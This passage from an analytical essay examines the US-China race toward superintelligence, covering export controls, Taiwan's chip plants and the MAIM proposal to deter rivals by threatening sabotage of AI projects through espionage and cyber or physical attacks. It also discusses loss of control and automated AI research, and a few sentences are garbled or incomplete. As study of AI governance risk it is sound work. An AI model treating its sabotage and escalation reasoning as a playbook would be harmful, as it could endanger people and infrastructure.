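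### Whether the race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman think the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model for superintelligence. They start from the assumptions behind the American case for racing and argue that a race for a decisive military advantage would bring two other dangers besides making war more likely.

One risk of racing is losing control of the AI. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up or intervene in time, so a decisive advantage requires capabilities to advance very fast. Such a rapid advance would leave the least time to develop ways to control the new system. If the country that built it lost control, a system that could defeat every army would threaten that country too.

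The other danger is that, if people did keep control of the system, the few who ran it could overpower the rest of their own country, and courts and legislatures might be unable to stop them. An American victory could then end the liberal democracy that the race's supporters want to protect.

Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons a race might not provoke an attack, and find a problem with each. Rivals might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The United States might keep its progress secret, but rivals can see large data centres and track their energy use. Or rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to slow down for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the United States spend some of its time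 on safety, but by Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, a lead that large would also frighten China into attacking. Better security would not solve the problem either, because China would have more reason to use force if it could no longer keep up by stealing American research.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for the coordination game described above. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This threshold is much lower than the 60 percent in the earlier example because they assume that racing is far worse than mutual restraint.

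Much of the dispute is therefore about how much harm to expect from racing. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. A government confident that it could control superintelligence and deter an attack would again face the prisoner's dilemma. Even a worried government might race. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If American leaders think Chinese dominance would be as bad as human extinction, they will build superintelligence.

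Their argument is also weaker against more modest reasons for racing. A country might expect AGI to give it a large advantage in trade and conventional war, but not supremacy. Its rivals would then have less reason to attack, and it could still gain more from racing than it risked.

The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when two countries would race to build superintelligence and when they would pause. It allows the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence to exceed the value of winning, and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. When that cost is low and the countries are nearly level, racing is the only stable outcome. When it is high enough, both do better by pausing. In between, both may prefer to pause but not trust each other to do so. If one country is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to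 overtake it. The 15 percent comes from surveys in which AI researchers disagreed widely, so these cases are more useful than the exact boundaries between them.

### Whether a slow approach is more dangerous

Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues nearly the opposite of Katzke and Futerman. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period when everyone knows that AGI is coming but nobody knows how close the others are. Governments in that position assume the worst, arm in response, and may decide to strike before they fall further behind. She compares this period to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and clashed over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Spies could at least count missiles then, whereas much AI progress is hidden in private code and data.

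A faster approach to AGI would shorten this period, provided governments could track one another's progress through signs such as published test results and each project's computing use. Kreps also expects AGI to make crises safer once it exists. Leaders could use it to simulate how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, and two governments whose simulations gave similar results would be less likely to misread each other.

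Whether a faster approach to AGI is safer depends on how dangerous each year of it is. If a slow approach took 20 years, with a 1 percent chance of war in each, the total risk would be about 18 percent. A fast approach that took 5 years would be safer only if the yearly risk stayed below about 4 percent. Kreps gives a reason to want fewer dangerous years, but speed may make each of them worse. In the bargaining model, uncertainty about a rival and sudden shifts in power can both cause war. A fast approach may reduce the uncertainty but make a sudden shift more likely.

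Speed may also reduce the openness Kreps relies on. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, says competition is already leading companies to cut corners. Outside testers often get days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. He adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do. Governments in a race would have even more reason for secrecy. Kreps acknowledges that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by opening its programme when its rival does not, and hopes states will open up in small steps.

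Knowing more about a rival does not always help, either. Roussel and colleagues cite an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which teams that know too much about each other's progress neglect safety. In Roussel and colleagues' own model, doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive. Kreps is concerned with misjudging a rival's intentions, so these results do not refute her, but clear evidence that AGI was close could end that doubt and intensify the race. Her case is strongest if AGI is far off, and she assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away.

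### Chip controls as economic prevention

A government can also try to slow its rival down without force or sabotage. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences, which it would usually refuse, for selling China the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make advanced chips. It also restricted Americans from helping Chinese plants make advanced chips, and claimed authority over some chips that foreign companies make with American technology.

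The department said that China used advanced chips to build weapons, speed up military decisions and violate human rights. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim. He said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Pursuing that lead is prevention by economic means, since it aims to limit China's future strength.

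The controls have had gaps from the start. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made slightly weaker versions for the Chinese market, and the department tightened its rules a year later to stop their sale. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had enough of them to train the model that drew worldwide attention in early 2025. But its founder said in 2024 that his main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, which suggests the controls held Chinese developers back to some degree.

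Donald Trump's administration used the controls more as a bargaining tool. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, then allowed them again within months. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200, but not its newest chips, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the controls had been repeatedly loosened. Permission to sell does not guarantee sales, since Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025, partly to support Chinese chipmakers.

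Effective export controls would slow China down, so Washington would have less to fear from a Chinese AGI and less need to monitor China's progress. But China's leaders would expect a larger shift in power against them and have less hope of preventing it by racing. By the reasoning at the start of this section, that makes the alternatives to racing more attractive. The controls also become less effective over time, because they give China a reason to develop its own chip industry. An American government that expected AGI within a few years would accept this, but one that expected it in the 2040s might be helping China become self-sufficient.

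### Copeland on trade, and Japan in 1941

Liberal writers have long argued that trade prevents war by making it expensive, while realists reply that dependence on foreigners makes a state insecure and more likely to fight for what it needs. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Copeland argues that the effect of trade depends on whether a dependent state expects it to continue. If it does, the state has good reason to keep the peace. If the state expects to be cut off, it foresees its own decline, and war to secure supplies or markets becomes more attractive.

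An example with invented numbers shows how the same dependence on trade can encourage either peace or war. Suppose a country would gain 20 if trade continues, lose 30 if its partners end it, and lose 10 if it goes to war. It does better by keeping the peace only if it thinks trade has more than a 40 percent chance of continuing. A country that would gain or lose only 5 from trade would never find war worthwhile.

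Japan in 1941 is the best-known case. It had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. In 1940 the American government restricted sales of aviation fuel and scrap metal. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, and Britain and the Dutch government in exile did the same. Some historians think Roosevelt meant to allow some oil sales, but officials never released the money to pay for them, so the freeze became an embargo.

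The navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told the emperor that Japan had oil for about two years, or a year and a half if it fought. He favoured striking soon, though he admitted he was not sure of victory. Japan's planners also expected their fleet's strength to fall from about 70 percent of the American fleet's in late 1941 to about 30 percent by 1944. The United States would restore trade only if Japan withdrew from China and Indochina. The prime minister, Hideki Tojo, feared that withdrawal would endanger Japan's hold on Manchuria and Korea. In November he warned that waiting would make Japan a "third-class nation" within two or three years. On 7 December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet away while it seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

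The embargo does much to explain why Japan went to war with the United States when it did. It explains less about the wider conflict, because Japan lost its trade by trying to conquer its neighbours and could have regained its oil supply by giving up those conquests. The case is therefore good evidence that cutting off a dependent state can make it attack if it is already committed to aims it will not abandon, but weaker evidence that controls would provoke a state that is not at war.

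China's situation differs from Japan's. The United States cut off nearly all of Japan's oil, but it restricts only the most advanced chips and sells China some of those. Japan could estimate how many months its oil would last, whereas chips already installed in Chinese data centres keep working. China can make less advanced chips at home, and it also has leverage over the United States. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and motors, and Washington soon agreed to a truce. Copeland's theory gives some support to the recent loosening of American controls, which should improve China's expectations of trade, though a policy that changes every few months may not have that effect.

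The comparison with Japan becomes closer if Chinese leaders believe that AGI is near and will be decisive. They would then have limited time to overcome a shortage of advanced chips, as Japan did with oil. A government that expects the first country with AGI to dominate the rest might see a mortal threat in controls that would be a nuisance if it saw AI as one industry among many.

### Taiwan's chip plants

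Japan could hope to capture oilfields, and the nearest equivalent for China is Taiwan, where the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) has made roughly nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips for most of this decade. The island lies about 160 kilometres from the mainland, and Beijing claims it as Chinese territory.

Capturing Taiwan's chip plants would probably not give China the chips. In 2022 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that an invasion would leave the plants unable to operate, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. An invasion might also destroy the plants. In a 2021 article, "Broken Nest", the strategists Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy the plants itself, to make the island less worth conquering.

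China might instead gain by depriving others of chips. If American companies depend on Taiwan for their best chips, and controls keep those chips from China, a war or blockade that stopped production would hurt the United States more than China in the AI race. Tighter controls strengthen this motive because they leave China with less to lose. But losing the plants would cut off future chips while existing data centres kept running, so it probably wouldn't stop an American project that was months from success, though it could slow one that still needed years of new chips.

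The case for restraint is that a war would ruin both sides' economies. China buys large numbers of less advanced chips from Taiwan for the electronics it makes and exports. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over the island would cost the world about $10 trillion, or a tenth of its output. Taiwan's chip plants, which many Taiwanese call their "silicon shield", also give the United States a reason to defend the island. That reason will weaken if TSMC moves more of its advanced production to its new plants in Arizona, though China would also gain less by cutting off Taiwan.

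The dispute over Taiwan predates TSMC by decades. Beijing has claimed the island since 1949, and the two sides fought over offshore islands in the 1950s, three decades before the company was founded. For now, Taiwan's chip plants probably do more to deter a Chinese attack than to encourage one, since a war would badly hurt China and would not give it working plants. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. That danger would be greatest if China had lost access to Taiwan's best chips, believed they were helping the United States gain a decisive advantage, and thought it still had time to prevent this.

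## Sabotage as a deterrent: the MAIM proposal and its critics

If a government concludes that neither racing nor export controls will stop a rival from reaching superintelligence first, its next option short of war is sabotage. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the prospect of sabotage as a deterrent, which they named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

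*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects three alternatives to MAIM. It argues that leaving AI unregulated would give terrorists and rivals dangerous capabilities. A voluntary pause would collapse, because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify that others had stopped. An American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would be easy to see from space, and China would not wait for it to succeed.

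### The premise and the ladder

MAIM starts from the claim that a laggard loses whether the leader's project succeeds or fails. If the leader builds superintelligence and controls it, the laggard is at the leader's mercy. If the leader loses control, the laggard is in danger along with everyone else. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore expect any capable state to disable a rival's project before it reaches superintelligence, and they expect the rival to foresee this and not try. They think the United States and China are already in this position, without needing a treaty, because large AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to protect.

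*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of responses to a rival's AI project, starting with espionage and moving up to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and physical attacks on the same targets. At the top are wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI. The paper says physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

Most of their other recommendations aim to keep a clash on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. Each side should tell the other what the rungs are, so that neither mistakes an act of sabotage for the start of a war. Companies should build large data centres far from cities. Governments should open their projects to some inspection, so that a rival can tell an attempt at superintelligence from an ordinary commercial service. AI systems might eventually carry out the inspections and report only whether a site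 complied, to protect its secrets. States should also keep large stocks of AI chips away from reckless regimes, and agree not to build fortified data centres. The model for that agreement is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other.

The MAIM proposal mixes a forecast with a recommendation, as Wildeford and Delaney complained in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Someone could expect rivals to sabotage each other's projects and still think it a terrible idea to help them do it. Someone could also like the idea but doubt that any government would carry it out.

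### How it differs from mutual assured destruction

Under mutual assured destruction, each side can destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, so neither has a reason to attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the AGI race, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), puts this as a threshold. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy and D the damage from retaliation if it does not. Ignoring the small cost of mounting the strike, striking first pays only if the prize is worth more than

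(1 − π)D / π

If D is 100, a disarming strike with an even chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 100. If the chance is one in ten, the prize must be worth more than 900. In the model's AGI race, by contrast, waiting is unsafe because a state that comes second cannot retaliate afterwards and also suffers if the winner loses control.

MAIM shares that starting point, so the threat has to take effect before the project is finished. Under MAIM, a state threatens to make a rival's project fail, whereas a nuclear power threatens to punish an attack. Deterrence theorists call the first kind of threat denial and the second punishment, although the top rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder are also punishment.

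This difference worries Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to strike first successfully, whereas MAIM requires both to stay ready to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and say that critics are wrong to judge it by the assumptions of nuclear deterrence. In their view, a state would sabotage a project because it was dangerous, not in revenge, so it would need neither a force that could survive a first strike nor proof of who had attacked whom.

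That answers several of the seven contrasts Wildeford and Delaney draw between the two doctrines, such as the difficulty of tracing a cyberattack. But it also means that the long nuclear peace is not evidence that MAIM would work. Attacks on nuclear programmes are closer precedents. They delayed programmes more often than they ended them, and no state has carried one out against a nuclear-armed great power.

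### Seeing what a rival is doing

A state can only stop a dangerous project in time if it knows the project is dangerous. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that the United States and China can know this about each other's projects. Chips, data centres and computing power are the easiest to count, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which spies may miss. R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, needed much less computing power than its American rivals. Senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

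Arnold warns that the United States could err in two ways. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and sabotage a harmless project. Or it might miss a new kind of model and respond too late. Fast progress makes both errors more likely because it leaves less time to check, and a government that expects its rival to panic may act first. Spying is also dangerous because an agent monitoring a laboratory looks much like one who is there to steal its secrets.

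False alarms could outnumber correct ones even with good intelligence. If one foreign project in twenty were a real bid for dominance, and an intelligence agency flagged 90 percent of the real bids and 10 percent of the other projects, then out of a thousand projects it would flag 45 real bids and 95 harmless projects. About two alarms in three would be false.

China might also be able to watch and sabotage American projects when the United States could not do the same in return, in which case the "mutual" in MAIM would be an exaggeration. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, and calls their security shockingly lax. Chinese companies reveal a good deal by publishing their models, but he thinks foreign agents would find the companies much harder to infiltrate.

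In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published days after the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also feared premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Mazarr later quoted its warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply to both objections that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers. They argue that frightened governments would spy, misread one another and lash out even without MAIM, and that the proposal at least adds inspections and a known escalation ladder.

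They are right that MAIM did not create the problem, and a false alarm does less harm if the response is more spying rather than a missile strike. But a government that has prepared to sabotage its rival's projects, and has told its rival so, can act on a false alarm more quickly than one that has not.

A small game with invented payoffs shows how much depends on observation. The leader chooses to hold back or race, and the rival chooses whether to sabotage the leader's project.

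| | Rival leaves the project alone | Rival sabotages it |
|---|---|---|
| Leader holds back | Leader 60, rival 60 | Leader 40, rival 40 |
| Leader races | Leader 100, rival 0 | Leader 0, rival 30 |

If the rival can see what the leader is doing, it sabotages the leader's project only if the leader is racing. The leader expects this and holds back, as MAIM's supporters predict. If the rival can't see, no pair of fixed choices is stable, because the leader would race if the rival never sabotaged, and the rival would have no reason to sabotage if the leader never raced. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, with the leader racing 40 percent of the time and the rival sabotaging half the time. The rival then sabotages a harmless project in 30 percent of cases and lets a real race go ahead in 20 percent.

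*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a critical post on LessWrong, claims that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which neither side would gain by changing its own choice alone. In this game, the claim holds for choices made without randomizing if the rival cannot observe what the other side is doing, but it is false if the rival can.

### Where to draw the line

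In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international halt to superintelligence development, tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. He gives most weight to the first three: the forbidden act must be impossible without crossing the red line, the other side must be able to monitor that line, and both sides must understand where it is.

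Hendrycks has suggested an intelligence recursion, or fully automated AI research, as the line. Abecassis thinks this is the latest point at which anyone could draw it. If the recursion then moved quickly, a rival might not have time to notice and respond. Companies can also approach the line gradually, because AI already does a growing share of AI research. By Anthropic's own measure, the share of its research led by its models rose steeply during 2026, but it would be hard to name the month in which a rival should have objected. Even a company with no plan for a recursion gets closer to one whenever it trains a model that is better at programming.

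Abecassis also argues that the reasoning is circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that the threat of sabotage gives a state the leverage to demand inspections, but the state needs inspections to know when the threat should apply. To avoid this problem, it would first have to threaten something else, such as ordinary data centres, and the target would have strong reason to resist that as blackmail.

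Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving enough time to disrupt it. If that proved wrong, inspections could support an earlier line. More fundamentally, they argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without saying how devastating it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws that require "reasonable" conduct also work without defining it. If talks fail, the rival would learn from the first mild acts of sabotage that it had gone too far.

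The power grid comparison makes vague red lines look more workable than they would be for AI. Companies don't black out countries in the ordinary course of business, so everyone can stay well clear of that line. But AI companies do AI research every day, and their managers might not know which work had alarmed a foreign government. A vague line could therefore scare them away from harmless research or fail to stop dangerous research. Vagueness does less damage on the lowest rungs of the escalation ladder, where a misunderstanding can be corrected before it does much harm.

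Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating large amounts of computing power. Those activities are easier to monitor, but a rule there would delay much useful AI along with the dangerous kind.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Wildeford and Delaney point out that nuclear weapons are almost certain to do terrible damage, but nobody knows how well sabotage of an AI project would work. Companies can rebuild data centres or move their work elsewhere, and they may learn to spread training over many sites. Abecassis expects developers to notice interference and go back to an earlier saved version. He adds that even Stuxnet seems to have affected only a small share of the centrifuges it might have hit. In the tabletop exercises he has taken part in or followed, which he grants are a limited sample, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged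 each other in secret, which slowed both projects without stopping either.

Hendrycks and Khoja base their argument on how exposed AI projects are now. They point out that the data centres are large, that the companies guard their secrets badly, and that powerful states could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a company in a race would rather spend on getting ahead.

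The two sides are partly talking about different things. The critics doubt that sabotage can stop a project, while Hendrycks and Khoja's evidence mostly shows that it can hurt one. Suppose a project needs twelve months of work, and every six months an attack destroys three months of progress. The project still finishes, but it takes about 18 months. That delay could be enough for a laggard close behind to catch up, especially if it escaped similar damage.

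In his IAPS review of this debate, Oscar Delaney suggests that sabotage could also make a government distrust its own models. If it suspected tampering, it might not trust them with military work, which would make its lead less valuable. Sabotage could have this effect even if it achieved very little else, though suspicion might equally push the leader to start again in a better-protected place.

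### Losing the programme either way

The RAND commentary raises the more basic objection that the threat of sabotage may give a government little reason to stop racing. If the punishment for racing is losing the programme, and the way to avoid punishment is to give the programme up, then stopping has "essentially the same costs" as suffering an attack, in the words Hendrycks and Khoja quote from Rehman and colleagues, and the government might as well keep racing and hope it isn't attacked.

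Let W be what the leader gets if its bid succeeds, H what it gets by holding back, s the chance that a rival's sabotage stops the bid, and k the extra harm that the leader suffers by being stopped instead of stopping by choice. The leader races if

(1 − s)(W − H) > s × k

If k is zero, racing is the better choice whenever sabotage might fail. With W at 100 and H at 60, an extra harm of about 4.5 is enough to deter if sabotage works nine times in ten, but the extra harm must be at least 40 if sabotage works only half the time. Unreliable sabotage therefore has to come with heavy punishment. Abecassis reaches the same conclusion, arguing that because sabotage would probably only delay a project, and the prize might be permanent dominance, MAIM would have to rely on threats against wider targets, which are more likely to lead to war.

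The extra harm is unlikely to be zero. A government that races and fails loses its investment, antagonises its rival, and may fall behind the saboteur's undamaged programme. Much also depends on H, because holding back is attractive if the rival does the same but pointless if the rival uses the pause to catch up. Delaney expects that China would have to limit its own work to get the United States to accept limits, and that trying to sabotage American projects while racing ahead would probably lead to escalation. The threat of sabotage may therefore work better as a way to enforce an agreement than as a substitute for one.

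Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a route to such a bargain, because no wary government would agree to stop without a way to catch and stop a state that cheats. They also say that MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to race regardless. Mild sabotage would show that other states were serious, the rival would have to spend money on protection, and threats against the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, might steer it towards safer ones. If it fortified its project anyway, other states would have proof of its hostile intentions and could consider "sober next steps".

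The last of these arguments is troubling because it treats protection as proof of aggression. A company might fortify its data centres against thieves, terrorists or sabotage without planning to dominate the world. Preventive wars begin with this kind of reasoning, and at this point on the escalation ladder the next step could well be a physical attack.

### Who would carry out the threat

Wildeford and Delaney note that those attacks could themselves be deterred. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a Chinese leader might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American warning to show that vague threats work. If it does work, it protects American data centres as well as the power grid, which weakens China's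 threat of sabotage.

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues also argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The IAPS review adds that China's longest-range missiles do not seem to allow a strike that the United States would know in advance was not nuclear. China may therefore lack one of the higher steps on the escalation ladder, leaving it few options between cyberattacks and a strike that looks like the start of a nuclear war.

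Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp the stakes. Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also reject the RAND complaint that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive", and say this better describes the attempt at total dominance than the effort to prevent it. A government that shared their view of superintelligence could accept sabotage as self-defence, but one that saw the target as an ordinary industrial project would not, and its allies might not either.

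A state can, however, threaten a risk of war rather than certain war. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Andreas Kluth recalls an image from the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling, who imagined two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither can credibly threaten to burn them both, but each can act in ways that make a fire more likely. Kluth thinks this game of Chicken describes AI better than stable deterrence does. It also fairly describes how escalating sabotage would put pressure on a rival. The threat is believable because events might get out of hand, so making it safer would also make it weaker.

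Delaney has quantified his doubts. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that it would then sabotage American work enough to delay it by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. The steps are not independent, as he partly acknowledges, since China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to fight. The estimates are one person's judgement, but they show that an outcome can be unlikely even when each step towards it is plausible.

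### Whether MAIM closes a window or opens one

In the bargaining model, a laggard attacks because a shift in power is coming and the leader cannot credibly promise not to exploit it. If the leader's project remained vulnerable to sabotage, that would partly solve this problem. The laggard would have less reason to act now because it could stop the project later if the leader broke its promise.

The laggard's choice then depends on whether its rival stays vulnerable to sabotage. In an invented example, a laggard scores a roughly even balance of power at 80 and its rival's dominance at 10. Sabotage this year would work 80 percent of the time and bring retaliation that subtracts 10 whether or not it worked, so acting now is worth 56. If the laggard waits, the rival may bid for dominance next year, and the laggard will try to sabotage it then. The example generously assumes that successful sabotage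 prevents the rival's dominance for good.

| Chance that sabotage works next year | Value of waiting if a bid is 20% likely | Value of waiting if a bid is 50% likely | Value of sabotage now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75 | 68 | 56 |
| 50% | 71 | 58 | 56 |
| 20% | 67 | 47 | 56 |

If sabotage will work as well next year as it does now, the laggard does better to wait, however likely a bid is. If the chance of success is about to fall to 20 percent, the laggard does better to act now once it thinks a bid is more than about 36 percent likely, even though the project it sabotages might never have become dangerous.

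A rival that wants to stop the leader thus has to act before the leader becomes immune to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that hardly anyone will try to become immune by building underground, since it would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre, cost several hundred billion dollars, and leave the site open to sabotage during construction. Those are good reasons for a company not to start. If a government started anyway, the slow construction would give its rival several years to attack and a fairly good idea of when the chance would be gone. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that rumours of such a project could have a similar effect.

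A leader might also become immune to sabotage without building fortified facilities. Its own AI might make its networks much harder to break into. Better algorithms might let it train dangerous models on fewer chips, in places nobody was watching. It might also promise massive retaliation for any sabotage. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, called this "effective hardening" and considered it plausible but destabilising. A laggard can lose its ability to sabotage in any of these ways, or because its spies are caught, with no construction to warn either side that the balance has changed.

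The leading state also has a window of vulnerability. While its project is exposed to sabotage, it has reason to hide its progress and finish quickly. This is a central objection to MAIM for Mazarr, because a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes may be able to prevent the strike. Van Evera describes rising states behaving the same way, hiding their strength and hurrying through the years when they are vulnerable.

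Hardening is therefore hard to classify as stabilising or destabilising. A rival gains nothing by attacking a project that is already safe from attack, but if the project will only be safe in two years, the rival has a reason to attack before then. Cold War strategists generally welcomed protection for missile silos, because the missiles were meant to survive and retaliate, but worried about defences for cities, which might let a state attack without fear of retaliation. Protecting a data centre that runs a country's hospitals and banks is more like protecting silos, and protecting one that is building a decisive strategic advantage is more like defending cities, though the two data centres may look the same from outside.

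The ban on fortified data centres is meant to keep this window from closing, but it can't stop changes in algorithms or cyberdefence. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves expect MAIM to hold only for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement. MAIM is most likely to calm a laggard early in that period. Unless inspections are working before the vulnerability runs out, MAIM also gives the laggard a reason to strike near the end of the period.

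### Security neither too strong nor too weak

In a May 2025 MIRI report on AI governance, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher consider four futures. One of them, "Threat of Sabotage", describes a similar world: countries slow one another's AI development by sabotage and the fear of it. This works only if the security of AI projects is weak enough for rivals to see what a project is doing and interrupt it, but strong enough to keep them from stealing the models, which would spread dangerous capabilities to more and more actors. Barnett and Scher consider this future too dangerous to aim for and prefer an internationally agreed halt.

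Theft has a more ambiguous effect on the balance between two great powers. The commenter who defended MAIM counts stealing a model as sabotage because it narrows the gap that the trailing state fears. But theft also speeds up the race, and it doesn't reduce the danger of losing control of AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* contains the same tension. Its chapters on terrorism call for much better protection of AI models, while its chapter on deterrence depends on rival states being able to break in. Delaney concludes that people who favour MAIM should not want American companies to reach the highest standard of cybersecurity. A middle level of security that stops terrorists but not states is possible in principle, since the Chinese and American intelligence services can break into places that a terrorist group cannot. AI that helps amateurs to hack would shrink this difference. Both countries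 would also have to be at the right level at the same time, and on Arnold's account their levels of security are already far apart.

### How others have responded

Most of the newer strategic writing accepts the danger that MAIM describes but rejects its remedy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient, which is nearly the opposite of keeping it vulnerable, as MAIM would. Mueller co-wrote the 2025 RAND commentary, and its third author, Mazarr, now also favours resilience, along with promises not to attack. Delaney takes no position on whether MAIM is desirable, which he thinks depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely people are to learn to control superintelligence without a slowdown, and how much one minds sharing the future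 with China.

American policy has leaned towards the race that MAIM is supposed to prevent. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the president, contrasts the warnings of *Superintelligence Strategy* with Executive Order 14363 of November 2025, which launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The programme is about using AI for scientific research, so it is not the secret dash for superintelligence that *Superintelligence Strategy* warns about, but that might not reassure a rival that already suspected such a dash.

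China's minister of state security has written that American AI poses serious risks to China's infrastructure, according to the political science newsletter post *We're all going to die?*, but this stops well short of a threat to disable American systems. The post expresses doubt that nuclear theory applies to AI, and asks whether an AI system can be deterred at all. MAIM avoids part of that problem by addressing its threats to governments. But governments would have to believe the threats and know which of their companies' projects had provoked them, and a company that lost control of a system by accident would not have been weighing those threats.

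## Reassurance, resilience and a slower pace

MAIM would keep the peace by leaving AI projects open to attack. Other proposals are meant to remove the reason for attacking. In the bargaining model, Arvany goes to war when fighting now is worth more to it than the best peace it can count on. A policy can therefore prevent the war by improving that peace, by making an attack less likely to work, or by making the shift in power smaller or slower. For AI, these three approaches are reassurance, resilience, and a slower or more widely shared advance.

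### Promises about power not yet held

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would leave them alone even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. Rivals fear "trampling", the paper's term for the United States using such an advantage to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest propose restraint because it could serve American interests, not as a favour to China. A preventive war against a near-equal would badly damage the United States even if it won, so giving up the option of trampling others may be worthwhile if it avoids one. American governments sometimes made a similar choice in the Cold War, when they designed their nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

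Such a promise has two weaknesses. Patell and Guest call the first the power-shift problem. A penalty that would hurt the United States today, such as a damaged reputation, might matter little once the country dominated the world. The second is the type-shift problem, in which intentions change. A new president may have different goals, and people who never wanted to dominate anyone may start to want it once it looks easy. Even if China trusted every current official in Washington, it could still worry about those in office in 2035.

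Private assurances don't help much, because an aggressive government would give the same ones. Scholars therefore look for costly signals, which convey intentions or change incentives by imposing a cost on the government that sends them. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds, according to when the government bears the cost and whether its later conduct affects that cost.

| Signal | When the government pays | Does keeping the promise save it money or trouble? | Example |
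|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would embarrass it if broken |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Mobilising troops |
| Installment costs | Later, often for years | No | Maintaining a base abroad |
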